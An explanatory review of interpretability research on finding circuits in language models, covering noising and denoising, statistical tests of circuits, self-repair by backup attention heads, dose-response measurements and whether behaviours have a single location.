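
Denoising ranks the name mover 9.6 second among the 144 heads, but noising ranks it 142nd, as if it harmed the task. The S-inhibition head 8.6 ranks 133rd under denoising and first under noising. Restoring an S-inhibition head can steer the name movers away from John, but the corrupted prompt doesn't contain Mary for them to copy instead.

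Denoising measures a component's effect only while everything else is corrupted. That context is no more natural than one in which everything else is clean, so the "pure" effect is not the component's true importance. The top 26 heads by denoising include just one of the nine previous token, duplicate token and induction heads, while the top 26 by noising include all nine. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the interaction instead of trying to remove it.

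#### What makes the interaction large

Suppose that changing the prompt moves the component's output by δ_M and the bypass by δ_B, and that Ψ is the function that turns the residual stream into the final score. Then

|interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × (greatest curvature of Ψ)

Curvature here measures how quickly the slope of Ψ changes over the region between the four runs. If Ψ is a straight line, there is no interaction, however far the two inputs move. If Ψ(*z*) = *z*², the curvature is 2. Starting from 0, moving the component by 1 and the bypass by 3 gives an interaction of 16 − 1 − 9 + 0 = 6, which is the product of the two movements and the curvature, 1 × 3 × 2.

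The bound implies that noising and denoising should agree best when the clean and corrupted prompts are similar. The rank correlations between the two, over all attention heads, fit this:

| Task | Corrupted prompt | Model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI | Swaps the names | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
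| Greater-than | The starting year ends in 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-than | The starting year ends in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The two IOI rows for GPT-2 small are the most informative, since only the corrupted prompt differs. The agreement nearly disappears in the last two rows, which cover larger models on the same tasks, so similar prompts alone do not explain the agreement.

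A researcher could keep the interaction small by choosing very similar prompts, but this changes what the test can find. With swapped names, noising ranks none of the four induction heads in the top 26, but with unrelated names it ranks one of them, head 5.5, second. These heads respond to a repeated name, which the swapped prompt still contains.

#### Benchmarks with almost no interaction

Researchers often test search methods on models whose circuits they know for certain. Many of these models come from Tracr, which compiles code in a simple language into transformer weights. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked 129 Tracr programs. In 99 of them, the interaction was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, it was still zero in nearly half the cases where patching a component changed the output.

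This happens because Tracr stores each variable in a separate set of directions in the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. A component interacts with its bypass only if a later operation combines the component's output with something else that the corruption changes, for example by comparing two counts.

When a model's components interact only weakly, a method that tests them one at a time loses little by ignoring interactions. Its score on such a model is weak evidence of how it would do on GPT-2, where interactions can be larger than the components' individual effects. One example is the list-reversing Tracr program on which ACDC separated the circuit's edges perfectly.

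Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) had already objected in *InterpBench* that compiled transformers are unrealistic because most of their weights and activations are zero. They trained transformers to carry out the same programs, which gives weights much closer to those of ordinary models. The count of 99 is for the compiled programs, so the trained versions may contain more interaction. But they were also trained so that swapping a circuit component's activation changes the output just as it would in the original program. This makes it hard for another component to compensate, as the IOI backup heads do.

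### When removing more does less damage

The interaction between the IOI circuit and the rest of the model is large enough to break monotonicity. Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched the circuit's 26 heads, the 118 heads outside it, and all 144 together, using values from prompts with unrelated names:

| Heads patched | Fall in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 118 heads outside the circuit | 1.44 |
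| The circuit's 26 heads | 4.75 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

If the groups were independent, patching all the heads would have an effect of 6.19. The actual effect is 2.52 smaller (the figures are rounded), and it is also smaller than the effect of patching the circuit alone. The same was true for 860 of the 1,000 individual prompt pairs, so a few unusual prompts don't explain the result.

The 118 heads outside the circuit contribute 1.44 to the right answer while the circuit works. Once the circuit is patched, they push the model towards the wrong name, and patching them as well raises the logit difference by about 1.08.

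Suppose a halving search counts a group of heads as important if patching it lowers the score by more than 4. Testing all 144 heads together gives a no, so the search stops, even though testing a particular 26 of them together would have given a yes. With a sufficiency test, whether the search goes wrong depends on the threshold. Keeping only the other 118 heads gives a worse score than keeping none, but neither comes close to reproducing the behaviour, so any reasonable threshold rejects both.

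The result also depends on the replacement value. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) had seen the same pattern in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* when they removed edges instead of heads. When they used replacement values from a corrupted prompt, knocking out the whole model had less impact than knocking out the published circuit for both the IOI and greater-than tasks. This did not happen when they used zeros.

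### Three statistical tests of a circuit

Shi and colleagues also developed tests of whether a circuit produces a behaviour alone or the remaining branch contributes to it. They applied the tests to six circuits. Two are Tracr programs, where one reverses a list and the other calculates the proportion of tokens that are "x". The other four are published circuits for IOI, greater-than, induction (continuing a repeated sequence) and docstrings (completing the documentation of Python functions).

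Each test starts from a null hypothesis and calculates a p-value, which is the probability of getting evidence against the hypothesis at least as strong as the evidence observed if the hypothesis were true. Shi and colleagues reject a hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05.

The equivalence test checks whether the circuit matches the full model. If it does, each should score higher than the other on about half the prompts. The null hypothesis is that the circuit scores higher on between 40% and 60% of prompts. The test ignores the size of the differences, so a circuit that is always very slightly worse fails, while one with large errors in both directions can pass.

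If the circuit alone produces the behaviour, the rest of the model should score no better on prompts where the full model does well than on prompts where the full model does badly. The null hypothesis is that the scores of the full model and the rest of the model are statistically independent.

The minimality test checks whether each edge of the circuit matters more than an irrelevant one. Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new edges and record the change in score. They repeat this 1,000 or 10,000 times, then compare these changes with the change from removing each of the circuit's own edges. The null hypothesis for an edge is that removing it changes the score more than removing at least 90% of the random edges does. The circuit fails if the test rejects this hypothesis for any edge, after a correction for the number of edges.

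#### How the independence test works

An ordinary correlation can miss a relationship that isn't a straight line. For example, if the damaged model scores well on the easiest and hardest prompts and badly on those in between, the correlation may be zero. Shi and colleagues therefore use the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). *A Kernel Statistical Test of Independence* (Gretton, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2007) turned this criterion into a test of whether two quantities are related in any way.

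HSIC compares prompts in pairs. For prompts *i* and *j*, let *K*ᵢⱼ be the similarity of the damaged model's two scores and *L*ᵢⱼ the similarity of the full model's. After centring both sets of similarities so that their averages are zero,

HSIC = (1/*n*²) Σ *K*ᵢⱼ *L*ᵢⱼ

for *n* prompts. The value is large if prompts that get similar scores from one model also get similar scores from the other. Since its size is hard to interpret directly, the test compares it with shuffled data:

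1. Score every prompt with the full model, and again with the circuit knocked out.
2. Calculate HSIC for the two lists of scores.
3. Shuffle the full model's scores, so that they no longer belong to the same prompts, and calculate HSIC again.
4. Repeat the shuffle many times. The p-value is the proportion of shuffles that give a higher HSIC than the real pairing.

If few shuffles do so, the real pairing contains a relationship that chance would rarely produce.

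#### Results for six circuits

In the tests for equivalence and independence, the researcher hopes the null hypothesis is true, so a circuit passes when the test does not reject that hypothesis.

| Circuit | Prompts where the circuit beats the model | Equivalence | Independence (p-value) | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, list reversal | None, always tied | Pass | Pass (1.000) | Pass |
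| Tracr, proportion | None, always tied | Pass | Pass (1.000) | Pass |
| Induction | 3% | Fail | Pass (0.669) | Pass |
| Docstring | 10% | Fail | Fail (0.01) | Unclear |
| IOI | 24% | Fail | Fail (0.01) | Fail |
| Greater-than | 7% | Fail | Fail (0.000) | Fail |

Shi and colleagues report in their main text that the docstring circuit passes the minimality test, but in their appendix they report that only the induction and Tracr circuits pass, so the docstring result is unclear. They also report in the appendix that fewer than half of the docstring edges differ significantly from the random ones. Some of the failures are substantial, since about 50% of the edges in the greater-than circuit and 20% of those in the IOI circuit can be removed with little effect on faithfulness.

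Every discovered circuit failed at least one of the strict tests, so Shi and colleagues also compared the circuits with random ones. In all four cases, knocking out the circuit did significantly more damage than knocking out a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model. The published circuits therefore contain edges that matter, even though other parts of the model also carry some of the behaviour.

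#### What independent scores say about mechanisms

Statistical independence concerns how scores vary from prompt to prompt, so the researcher also has to check the average score after the circuit is knocked out. If the model still prefers the right name by exactly 2 logits on every prompt after the knockout, the circuit passes the independence test, because a constant is independent of everything. Yet the rest of the model gets every answer right without the circuit.

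A fail is just as ambiguous. Both models receive the same prompts, and some names are more common than others. If a common name raises the score in both, the scores are related even if the remaining components carry no information about who receives the drink.

Whether two branches' outputs are correlated doesn't show whether the branches interact. Suppose that branches A and B each output +1 or −1, independently of one another, and the model multiplies the outputs. Knowing one output doesn't help predict the other, but replacing A's output with 0 removes B's effect. Now suppose that A and B both respond to the same word and the model adds their outputs. The outputs rise and fall together, but removing A doesn't change B's effect. The four-run design gives the right answer in both cases because it intervenes on the branches instead of observing how they vary.

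The induction circuit was the only discovered circuit to pass, but its pass is also weak evidence of independence. The induction data contained only 40 sequences, and a test on a small sample can miss real dependence. Shi and colleagues did not study how often their test does this. They also used zero ablation for only this one of the four circuits, so its better result may partly reflect the replacement value.

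## What happens when the model compensates for a removed component?

The three name mover heads in the IOI circuit copy "Mary" to the output, yet GPT-2 small does almost as well without them. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, zeroing all three lowers the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, a drop of about 11%. A test that required a drop of at least 20% would return "no" for these heads, even though they write most of the answer.

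The behaviour survives because other heads change their contributions, an effect called self-repair. The best-known heads that do this are the eight backup name movers. Ablating one of them in the intact model lowers the score by only about 0.05 on average, so a search that tested them one at a time would discard them too. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

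The table shows how much each group of heads adds directly to the logit difference, before and after the removal.

| Heads | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 backup name movers | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.17 |

The remaining heads replace about 90% of what the name movers contributed. By the figures in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the backups supply only half of that replacement, although the paper credits them for it. The other half comes from heads outside both groups, including the two negative name movers. Wang and colleagues had already noticed that these two heads do less harm when the name movers are missing. A model can therefore compensate through components that do less harm as well as through components that help more.

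### From backup heads to the Hydra effect

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) recounts how the evidence built up after the discovery of the backup heads. In 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues observed compensation between whole layers of another language model, Chinchilla 7B. They named it the Hydra effect, after the mythical Greek monster that grew new heads whenever it lost one. In 2024 Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda attributed self-repair partly to LayerNorm and partly to a few late neurons that oppose an earlier head, but do so less when that head is missing. They concluded that the process was noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

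LayerNorm rescales the residual stream to a standard size before it enters a component. If removing a head makes the stream smaller, the rescaling enlarges everything left, including other contributions to the right answer. This would happen even if no component changed its behaviour.

Later tests suggest that rescaling is a minor cause of the compensation, at least in the cases they cover. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* repeats its ablations with the scale fixed at its original value, the backups keep about 80% of their growth in importance. In four larger models, Ahmad and colleagues estimate that rescaling explains at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked.

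### Testing each head twice

Conditional co-ablation looks for backups by measuring every head both before and after a removal:

1. Choose a primary set, such as the three name movers.
2. Ablate each of the other heads in the intact model, one at a time, and record how much the output changes.
3. Remove the primary set, ablate each of the other heads again, and record the further change.
4. Rank the heads by how much their effect grew.

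The score for head *u* is

score(*u*) = *E*(effect of *u* without the primary set) − *E*(effect of *u* in the intact model)

*E* measures the size of a change across the whole vocabulary. If an ablation changes the logit of token *t* by *v*ₜ, and *p*ₜ is the token's probability in the intact model, then

*E*(*v*) = Σ *p*ₜ(*v*ₜ − *v̄*)², where *v̄* = Σ *p*ₜ*v*ₜ

This is the variance of the logit changes, with more weight on probable tokens. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, and *E* is zero. The researcher doesn't need to know the right answer. With 141 candidate heads, the method takes 283 runs over the prompts, plus the clean run.

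#### Why the intact model can hide a backup

A simple formula shows why one measurement isn't enough. Suppose the score for "Mary" is

score = *q* + (1 − *q*)*b*

where *q* is 1 with the primary set present and 0 without it, and *b* is 1 normally and 0 when the researcher ablates the backup. With *q* = 1, the score is 1 whatever *b* is. Ablating the backup does nothing, and the gradient with respect to *b* is zero. Now add a component that also outputs 1 but has no influence on the score. In the intact model, the two components have the same activation, the same gradient and the same ablation effect. Any ranking that uses only these three facts must give them equal places. With *q* = 0, ablating the backup lowers the score from 1 to 0, while ablating the useless component still does nothing.

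The proof covers only facts about one component at a time. A researcher could still expose the backup by weakening the primary set slightly. With *q* = 0.9, ablating the backup lowers performance by 0.1. A researcher can also look for backups without removing anything, by ranking heads according to how closely the size of their output follows that of the name movers. In GPT-2 small, this finds the backups almost as well as co-ablation does.

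#### How well it finds the IOI backups

The comparison below uses AUROC, or AUC for short, to measure how reliably each method ranks backups above other heads.

| What the ranking uses | When measured | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of ablating each head | Intact model | 0.603 |
| Best of the gradient estimates | Intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of ablating each head | After removal | 0.758 |
| Growth in a gradient estimate | Both | 0.938 |
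| Growth in the ablation effect | Both | 0.941 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing measurements from before and after the removal, since gradients do nearly as well as exact ablation once the researcher subtracts one measurement from the other. Measuring only after the removal works less well because heads that were already important stay near the top of the ranking.

A researcher who followed up only the eight highest-ranked heads would find four of the eight documented backups, even though the ranking has an AUC of 0.941. The top 20 include six. Eight heads drawn at random would include fewer than one on average.

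Some of the apparent false positives may be real compensators. To check, *Conditional Co-Ablation* removes the name movers and holds a chosen group of heads at their original outputs, so that they can't respond. Holding the documented backups lowers the logit difference by a further 0.57. Holding the top eight heads from co-ablation lowers it by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for a random eight, though the random figure varies widely between draws. Holding the eight heads that a gradient method ranked highest lowers it by 1.36, even though none of them are documented backups. This fits the first table, in which half of the compensation comes from heads that are not backups.

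#### The researcher has to know what to remove

The backups might respond to any damage. *Conditional Co-Ablation* tests this by searching 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best match the name movers in depth, damage to the task and size of the change to the output. When these sets replace the name movers as the primary set, the AUC averages 0.40, slightly worse than chance. The backups therefore respond to the loss of the name movers in particular.

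The method's main limitation is that the analyst must supply the primary set. Using the S-inhibition heads instead of the name movers gives an AUC of 0.69, and using the induction heads gives 0.36. Adding one unrelated head to the three name movers lowers the AUC to 0.92, and adding four lowers it to 0.74. For IOI, Wang and colleagues had already identified the name movers by other means. A researcher who is still searching may have no such list, and self-repair makes it harder to compile one by ablation.

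Evidence from other mechanisms is weaker. Co-ablation scores correlated only weakly with the amount of repair each head contributed, as measured by holding that head at its original output. Across 12 tests on four types of head, the correlation was positive in 11 but averaged 0.12.

### Holding the backups still

Researchers can also prevent compensation instead of looking for its source. The idea comes from the study of actual causality, which is about what caused a particular event. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but if she hadn't thrown, Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. The bottle breaks even if we remove Suzy's throw, although her throw was what broke it. The solution is to hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit anything. Then the bottle survives whenever Suzy doesn't throw.

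In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues apply this to networks. They noise one group of components while pinning some later ones to their values on the clean prompt, so a pinned backup can't take over. This is why the name movers in their IOI comparison rank above the backups with pinning but below them without it.

The choice of what to pin matters because a component's normal influence also passes through later components. Pinning the name movers, for example, would hide much of what the S-inhibition heads do. Since researchers rarely know in advance which components to pin, Vaidyanathan and colleagues average over random choices.

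#### Searching without a list of primary components

The same paper's JuntaLearner search, which patches progressively smaller groups of heads, doesn't need a primary set. Its default group sizes are 20, 10, 6, 3 and 1 for GPT-2 small, and 142, 71, 43, 21 and 7 for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads.

Large groups can include both a component and its backup, which groups of one cannot. When all 144 heads of GPT-2 small are equally likely to be drawn, a group of 20 contains any given pair 1.8% of the time. As training continues, the method draws heads from damaging groups more often, so useful combinations recur. Smaller groups then separate the heads that did the damage from those that were only in the same group. The method moves on to the next size early if the top of the ranking has stopped changing.

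Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the resulting circuits with those from other methods on five tasks and three models. They scored each circuit in three ways, giving more weight to small circuits:

- **Removal** is the damage from patching the circuit, as a share of the damage from patching every head.
- **Faithfulness** is the performance that remains when they patch everything else.
- **Specific removal** is the removal score minus the average damage to the model's other tasks.

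| Method | Removal | Faithfulness | Specific removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best settings for each case | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one default per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact noising, one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Attribution, one gradient | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |

With one default setting per model, JuntaLearner is practically tied with exact patching, which ignores interactions. The top row looks better partly because it shows the best of 24 to 76 settings in each case. JuntaLearner's clearest advantage is speed on a large model. On the slowest task, training on Llama-3.1-8B took 14 to 16 minutes, compared with 97 minutes for exact patching. On the two smaller models, JuntaLearner took two to eight times as long as exact patching.

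Pinning every eligible component worsened all three scores on GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen3-1.7B, it improved specific removal but worsened the other two. One possible reason is that pinning blocks compensation during the search, while the rest of the model can respond freely when the scores are measured. None of the three default settings pins anything. Pinning is better suited to finding which heads produced the answer in the intact model. A researcher who wants to switch a behaviour off has to remove the backups as well.

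### Does anything switch on?

Ahmad and colleagues argue that a compensating component has a fixed response to an earlier signal, and that this response already counteracts the signal in the intact model. When the signal is removed, the component stops counteracting it, which looks like repair. On this account, the component does not wait for a failure, as the words "backup" and "repair" suggest.

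#### The dose scale

To test this, they vary the strength of the signal instead of simply deleting it. Suppose a neuron outputs *a* on a prompt and *a*′ on a matched prompt with the opposite answer, and let *m* be the midpoint between them. The output at dose λ is

*m* + λ(*a* − *a*′)/2

A dose of 1 is the normal value, 0 carries no information about which prompt it is, and −1 is the value from the opposite prompt. Any replacement value *v* also corresponds to a dose:

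λ = 2(*v* − *m*)/(*a* − *a*′)

The imaginary head from earlier outputs 4 when John is the repeated name and 6 when Mary is. The midpoint is 5, so mean ablation gives a dose of 0 for both prompts. Zero ablation is also meant to delete the signal, but it gives a dose of 5 for the John prompt and −5 for the Mary prompt, which makes the signal five times as strong in both cases and reverses it in the second.

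Even mean ablation is neutral only on average in a real model. Ahmad and colleagues calculate that it produces a dose outside the range from −1 to 1 on 40% of IOI prompt pairs for name mover 9.6 and on 8% for name mover 9.9.

#### A straight-line response

Their main experiment asked four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to judge whether statements were true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues set the dose in the core and measured the contribution of later neurons and other directions whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true", "wrong" and "fake". Within the range from −1 to 1, they propose that each contribution follows a line:

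contribution = own + γλ

The slope γ is the component's fixed response to the core, and "own" is what the component contributes when the core carries no information. A component with a negative slope is called a counterweight, and one with a positive slope is called a relay.

For example, one counterweight neuron in Mistral-7B has an own contribution of −0.39 and a slope of −0.40:

| Dose in the core | Contribution to the right verdict |
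|---|---|
| 1 (normal) | −0.79 |
| 0 (no signal) | −0.39 |
| −1 (reversed) | About 0 |

Removing the core's signal raises this neuron's contribution by 0.40. An ablation study would count that increase as compensation, although the neuron has only become less harmful.

Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 responded to it, meaning that their slope was reliably different from zero. A direction could meet this test without fitting a straight line well. There were 52 counterweights and 16 relays, but this ratio may not hold for other components, because the researchers chose directions with recognisable vocabulary.

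Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at 0.5 and −0.5 with a typical error of 9% of a direction's range. They explained 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. But these new doses lie between the fitted ones, where almost any smooth curve would do well. A quadratic curve through the same three points had about a sixth of the line's squared error, measured relative to the uncertainty of each result. The response is therefore smooth and roughly straight, with a small but detectable bend. Beyond a dose of −1, the response levels off, so the line predicts too large a change.

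Ahmad and colleagues also used the weights alone to compare the direction the core writes with the direction each later component reads. Components with closer alignment tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. The alignment doesn't give the sign of the slope, so it doesn't distinguish a counterweight from a relay.

#### The same test on the IOI circuit

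In GPT-2 small, Ahmad and colleagues changed the dose in name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and measured ten heads in the last two layers. Seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. The steepest slope was −0.89, for negative name mover 10.7, and the next was −0.13, for backup head 11.2. This suggests that the largest single source of apparent repair is head 10.7, which lowers the right answer's score less when the name movers' signal weakens.

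Three heads didn't pass. Head 11.10, the other negative name mover, had a curved response that became nearly straight when the researchers controlled head 10.7 along with the name movers. Backups 10.1 and 10.6 had slopes too small to distinguish from zero. *Conditional Co-Ablation* uses head 10.6 as its example of a dormant backup and reports that the head's direct contribution triples from 0.07 to 0.21 after the removal.

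The two results don't necessarily conflict, because one study measures what the head writes directly to the output, while the other includes its effects through later components. The interventions also differ, since changing the dose varies only what distinguishes two matched prompts, while zeroing a head also deletes whatever its output has in common on both. A later head could respond to the loss of that common part but not to changes in the dose. This also limits the claim that every ablation is a dose. The claim holds for a single neuron, because its output is one number and any replacement falls somewhere on the scale. But an attention head's output is a vector, and most vectors don't lie on the line between its values on the two prompts.

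### What would settle the disagreement

A straight line cannot show whether a component was dormant. In the formula *q* + (1 − *q*)*b*, ablating the backup lowers the result by 1 − *q*, a drop that is zero at full strength (*q* = 1) and grows linearly as *q* falls. The perfectly dormant backup in the proof is therefore also a perfect counterweight, with an own contribution of 1 and a slope of −1. The remaining disagreement is whether there is a threshold. A component with a fixed response would react slightly to a small loss, while one that switches on would not change until the loss was large enough.

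*Conditional Co-Ablation* contains a test of this. It scales down the three name movers in steps and measures the eight backups at each step:

| Share of the name movers' output removed | Size of the backups' output | Average cost of ablating one backup |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 0.047 |
| 25% | 1.038 | 0.062 |
| 50% | 1.077 | 0.076 |
| 75% | 1.114 | 0.090 |
| 100% | 1.150 | 0.104 |

The steps are almost equal, with no sign of a threshold. The backups also have nearly half their final effect before the removal begins, so the study's term "dormant" is too strong for them as a group. These two results from the same study favour a fixed response.

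These figures are averages over eight heads and many prompts. The average could rise smoothly even if each head switched on at a single point, provided that point varied between heads or prompts. Ahmad and colleagues also average over hundreds of prompt pairs. Measuring one head on one prompt at many closely spaced doses, especially just below normal, would help distinguish a gradual response from a switch.

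Comparing different kinds of damage also helps test whether a backup component reacts to the model's failure or responds in a fixed way to the loss of a particular signal. If it reacted to failure, it would respond to any equally harmful removal. Removing the matched sets of three heads did as much harm as removing the name movers but did not trigger the backups, which favours the fixed response.

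How the remaining components respond to a removal affects how much testing a search needs. If their responses are fixed and nearly linear, a researcher could estimate the compensation by weakening one component slightly and measuring how the others' effects change. If the responses have thresholds, only a large removal would reveal them.

### A behaviour with no backup found

Some behaviours do collapse after a small removal. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) studied whether a model expects a person or a thing to come next. "The bridge was inspected by the" should be followed by a person, such as an engineer, and "The bridge was flooded by the" by something like a storm. The researchers used a gradient method to find a circuit for this behaviour in GPT-2 small and three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Ablating the 20 highest-ranked connections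 reduced faithfulness to below 0.1 in all four.

Punzo and colleagues then looked for a backup by deleting the whole circuit and searching again in what was left. The best new circuit of any size had a faithfulness of about 0.0004. When they deleted only the top 20 connections, the best faithfulness was 0.056. They conclude that there is no strong, compact backup, though they don't rule out one that is spread across many connections or that a different search would find.

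The position of the deleted connections may explain much of this result. One of the highest-scoring connections runs from the input to the first MLP, which appears to prepare information about the verb for later layers. Without that connection, later components may lack the information they need, whether or not they could replace one another. The equivalent in the IOI circuit would be removing the heads that detect the repeated name, which the name movers and their backups both depend on. Deleting only the later MLPs that write the preference to the output would more closely match the experiment that revealed the IOI backups.

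## Does a behaviour have a single location?

A backup component gives a behaviour a second location, which shows up only when a researcher removes the first. A behaviour can also have more than one location in an intact model. Different prompts may depend on different components, and two separate circuits may each be enough for the same prompts. Even when only one route leads to the answer, the component that produces a signal may be several layers away from the one that a patch identifies. A search that always ends at one place does not reveal any of these complications.

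### When the prompts change

Most automated searches score each edge on every prompt, average the scores over the dataset, and return one circuit, however many mechanisms the prompts use. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, show how well averaging can hide a mixture of mechanisms. They combined equal numbers of prompts from two tasks and searched for a single circuit. One pair was addition and entity binding. In entity binding, the model reads a list of objects and the boxes that hold them, then has to name the object in a particular box. The table gives the faithfulness of circuits containing 5% of the edges in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

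| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The first two circuits are useless on each other's task, so the tasks appear to use different mechanisms. Yet the circuit from the mixed prompts does at least as well on each task as the circuit made for that task alone. Of its edges, 28% appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. A researcher who didn't know the dataset was mixed would see a high score and report one mechanism.

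Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, such as IOI prompts with three people instead of two. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others. Across three models, they compared 136 pairs of variants. In 43 pairs, each circuit worked on the other's variant. In 86, only one did, and in seven, neither did. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

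The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence of separate mechanisms. A one-way failure is harder to interpret, because one mechanism may include the other. The margin for counting a failure allows for chance variation in the test prompts, but not for the possibility that a second search might have found a different circuit.

#### Different circuits, same computation

That second source of variation is large in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, which changed only how common the words in the task were. Each prompt contains five words followed by a sixth, then ten unrelated words, then the first five again, and the model has to produce the sixth. The study used four word-frequency bands and a control condition that mixed them. It ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

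In the largest model, two circuits from different bands shared only 36.6% of their combined edges. Two circuits from the same band shared only 38.5%, so most of the difference between circuits from different bands came from repeating the search rather than from specialisation.

To test whether the remaining difference mattered, the study started with the edges that all five conditions shared and added the edges unique to one condition. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on the band where ACDC had found the extra edges and by 73.3 points on the others, so the supposedly specialised edges were almost equally useful on every band. In the four larger models, the edges common to at least three conditions alone recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. Many edges therefore seem interchangeable, like the inputs to an OR gate, and small differences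 in the data determine which of them ACDC keeps.

Circuits did not transfer perfectly between bands. In the largest model, circuits from rarer words scored 92.1% on common words, but circuits from common words scored 71.7% on rarer ones. The study attributes this to size, since the circuits from rarer words are larger and contain most of the other circuits' edges. To check that its methods could detect a real difference, the study also applied them to small transformers trained to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. The circuits in these transformers differed in both function and structure.

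#### Do the two results conflict?

They mostly don't, because the two studies changed different things. Asking about the eighth object instead of the first may require different steps, while copying a rare word requires the same steps as copying a common one. Both studies also show that shared edges are a poor guide to shared mechanisms. The circuits that failed in both directions in Rai and colleagues' tests had a median overlap of 45%, which is more than the 36.6% between bands in the largest Pythia model, where the circuits largely worked on each other's prompts. (The models and search methods differ, so this comparison is rough.)

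The two accounts could still differ on the 86 one-way pairs. To find out how many of those pairs involve different computations, one could repeat the search within each variant and test whether the extra edges help only that variant.

Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts before searching. Their method scores every edge on each prompt, clusters prompts with similar scores and finds a circuit for each cluster. The clustering completely separated prompts from different tasks. Of the seven pairs of variants that failed in both directions, four showed a clear divide between the variants when circuits came from these clusters, and two did when circuits came from random groups. On the other pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping, so the method works best where the differences are already large.

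#### One circuit per prompt

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) avoid averaging altogether in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. To find out why a head attends to a particular token, they split the head's input into the contributions of earlier components along each direction the head reads, then remove the largest contributions until the attention falls below a threshold. They repeat this for the components they find, which gives a circuit for a single prompt.

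On the IOI task, the circuits fall into groups. In GPT-2 small the grouping depends mainly on which name comes first, and in Pythia-160M on smaller differences in wording. When Franco and colleagues translated the task into other languages, the circuits reused many of the same components, but the signals passing between them were often specific to one language. A finding that a head takes part in the task can therefore hold across languages even when a finding about which direction carries the information does not.

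### When the unit changes

The size of the unit matters even within one language. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) measures how consistent and how specific circuits are. A circuit is consistent if the same units recur from prompt to prompt, and specific if removing it harms performance on its own task more than removing another task's circuit would.

They studied six tasks, including addition, IOI and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, the highest-scoring 10% of units formed the prompt's circuit. Units that appeared in at least half of these formed the task's circuit. The two measures are

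consistency = average share of a prompt's circuit that is also in the task's circuit

specificity gap = accuracy lost by ablating the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost by ablating the other tasks' circuits

| Unit | Scoring method | Median consistency | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | Edge attribution | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | Relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
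| Individual MLP neurons | Edge attribution | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Individual MLP neurons | Relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

(Relevance patching replaces the gradient with a signal that conserves the total attribution from layer to layer.)

Large units recur from one prompt to the next, but they mostly serve every task. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belong to all six task circuits. Fourteen of them are whole MLPs and the other three are attention heads, one of which attends mostly to the start of the text, whatever the task. Neurons are much more specific to a task, but few of them recur across prompts. Li and Subramani also tested learned features in one model, Gemma-2-2B, and found much the same pattern as for neurons.

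There are exceptions in both directions. Ablating the neuron circuit for IOI left IOI accuracy unchanged. Ablating the heads and MLPs that were in the addition circuit but not in another task's circuit removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and only 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks. Large components can therefore be specific to a behaviour, but a big drop in accuracy after ablation doesn't show that they are unless the researcher also measures other tasks.

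By one measure, the scoring method affects which units end up in a circuit more than the task does. The two methods' component circuits for the same task shared only 23% of their combined units, while edge attribution's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%.

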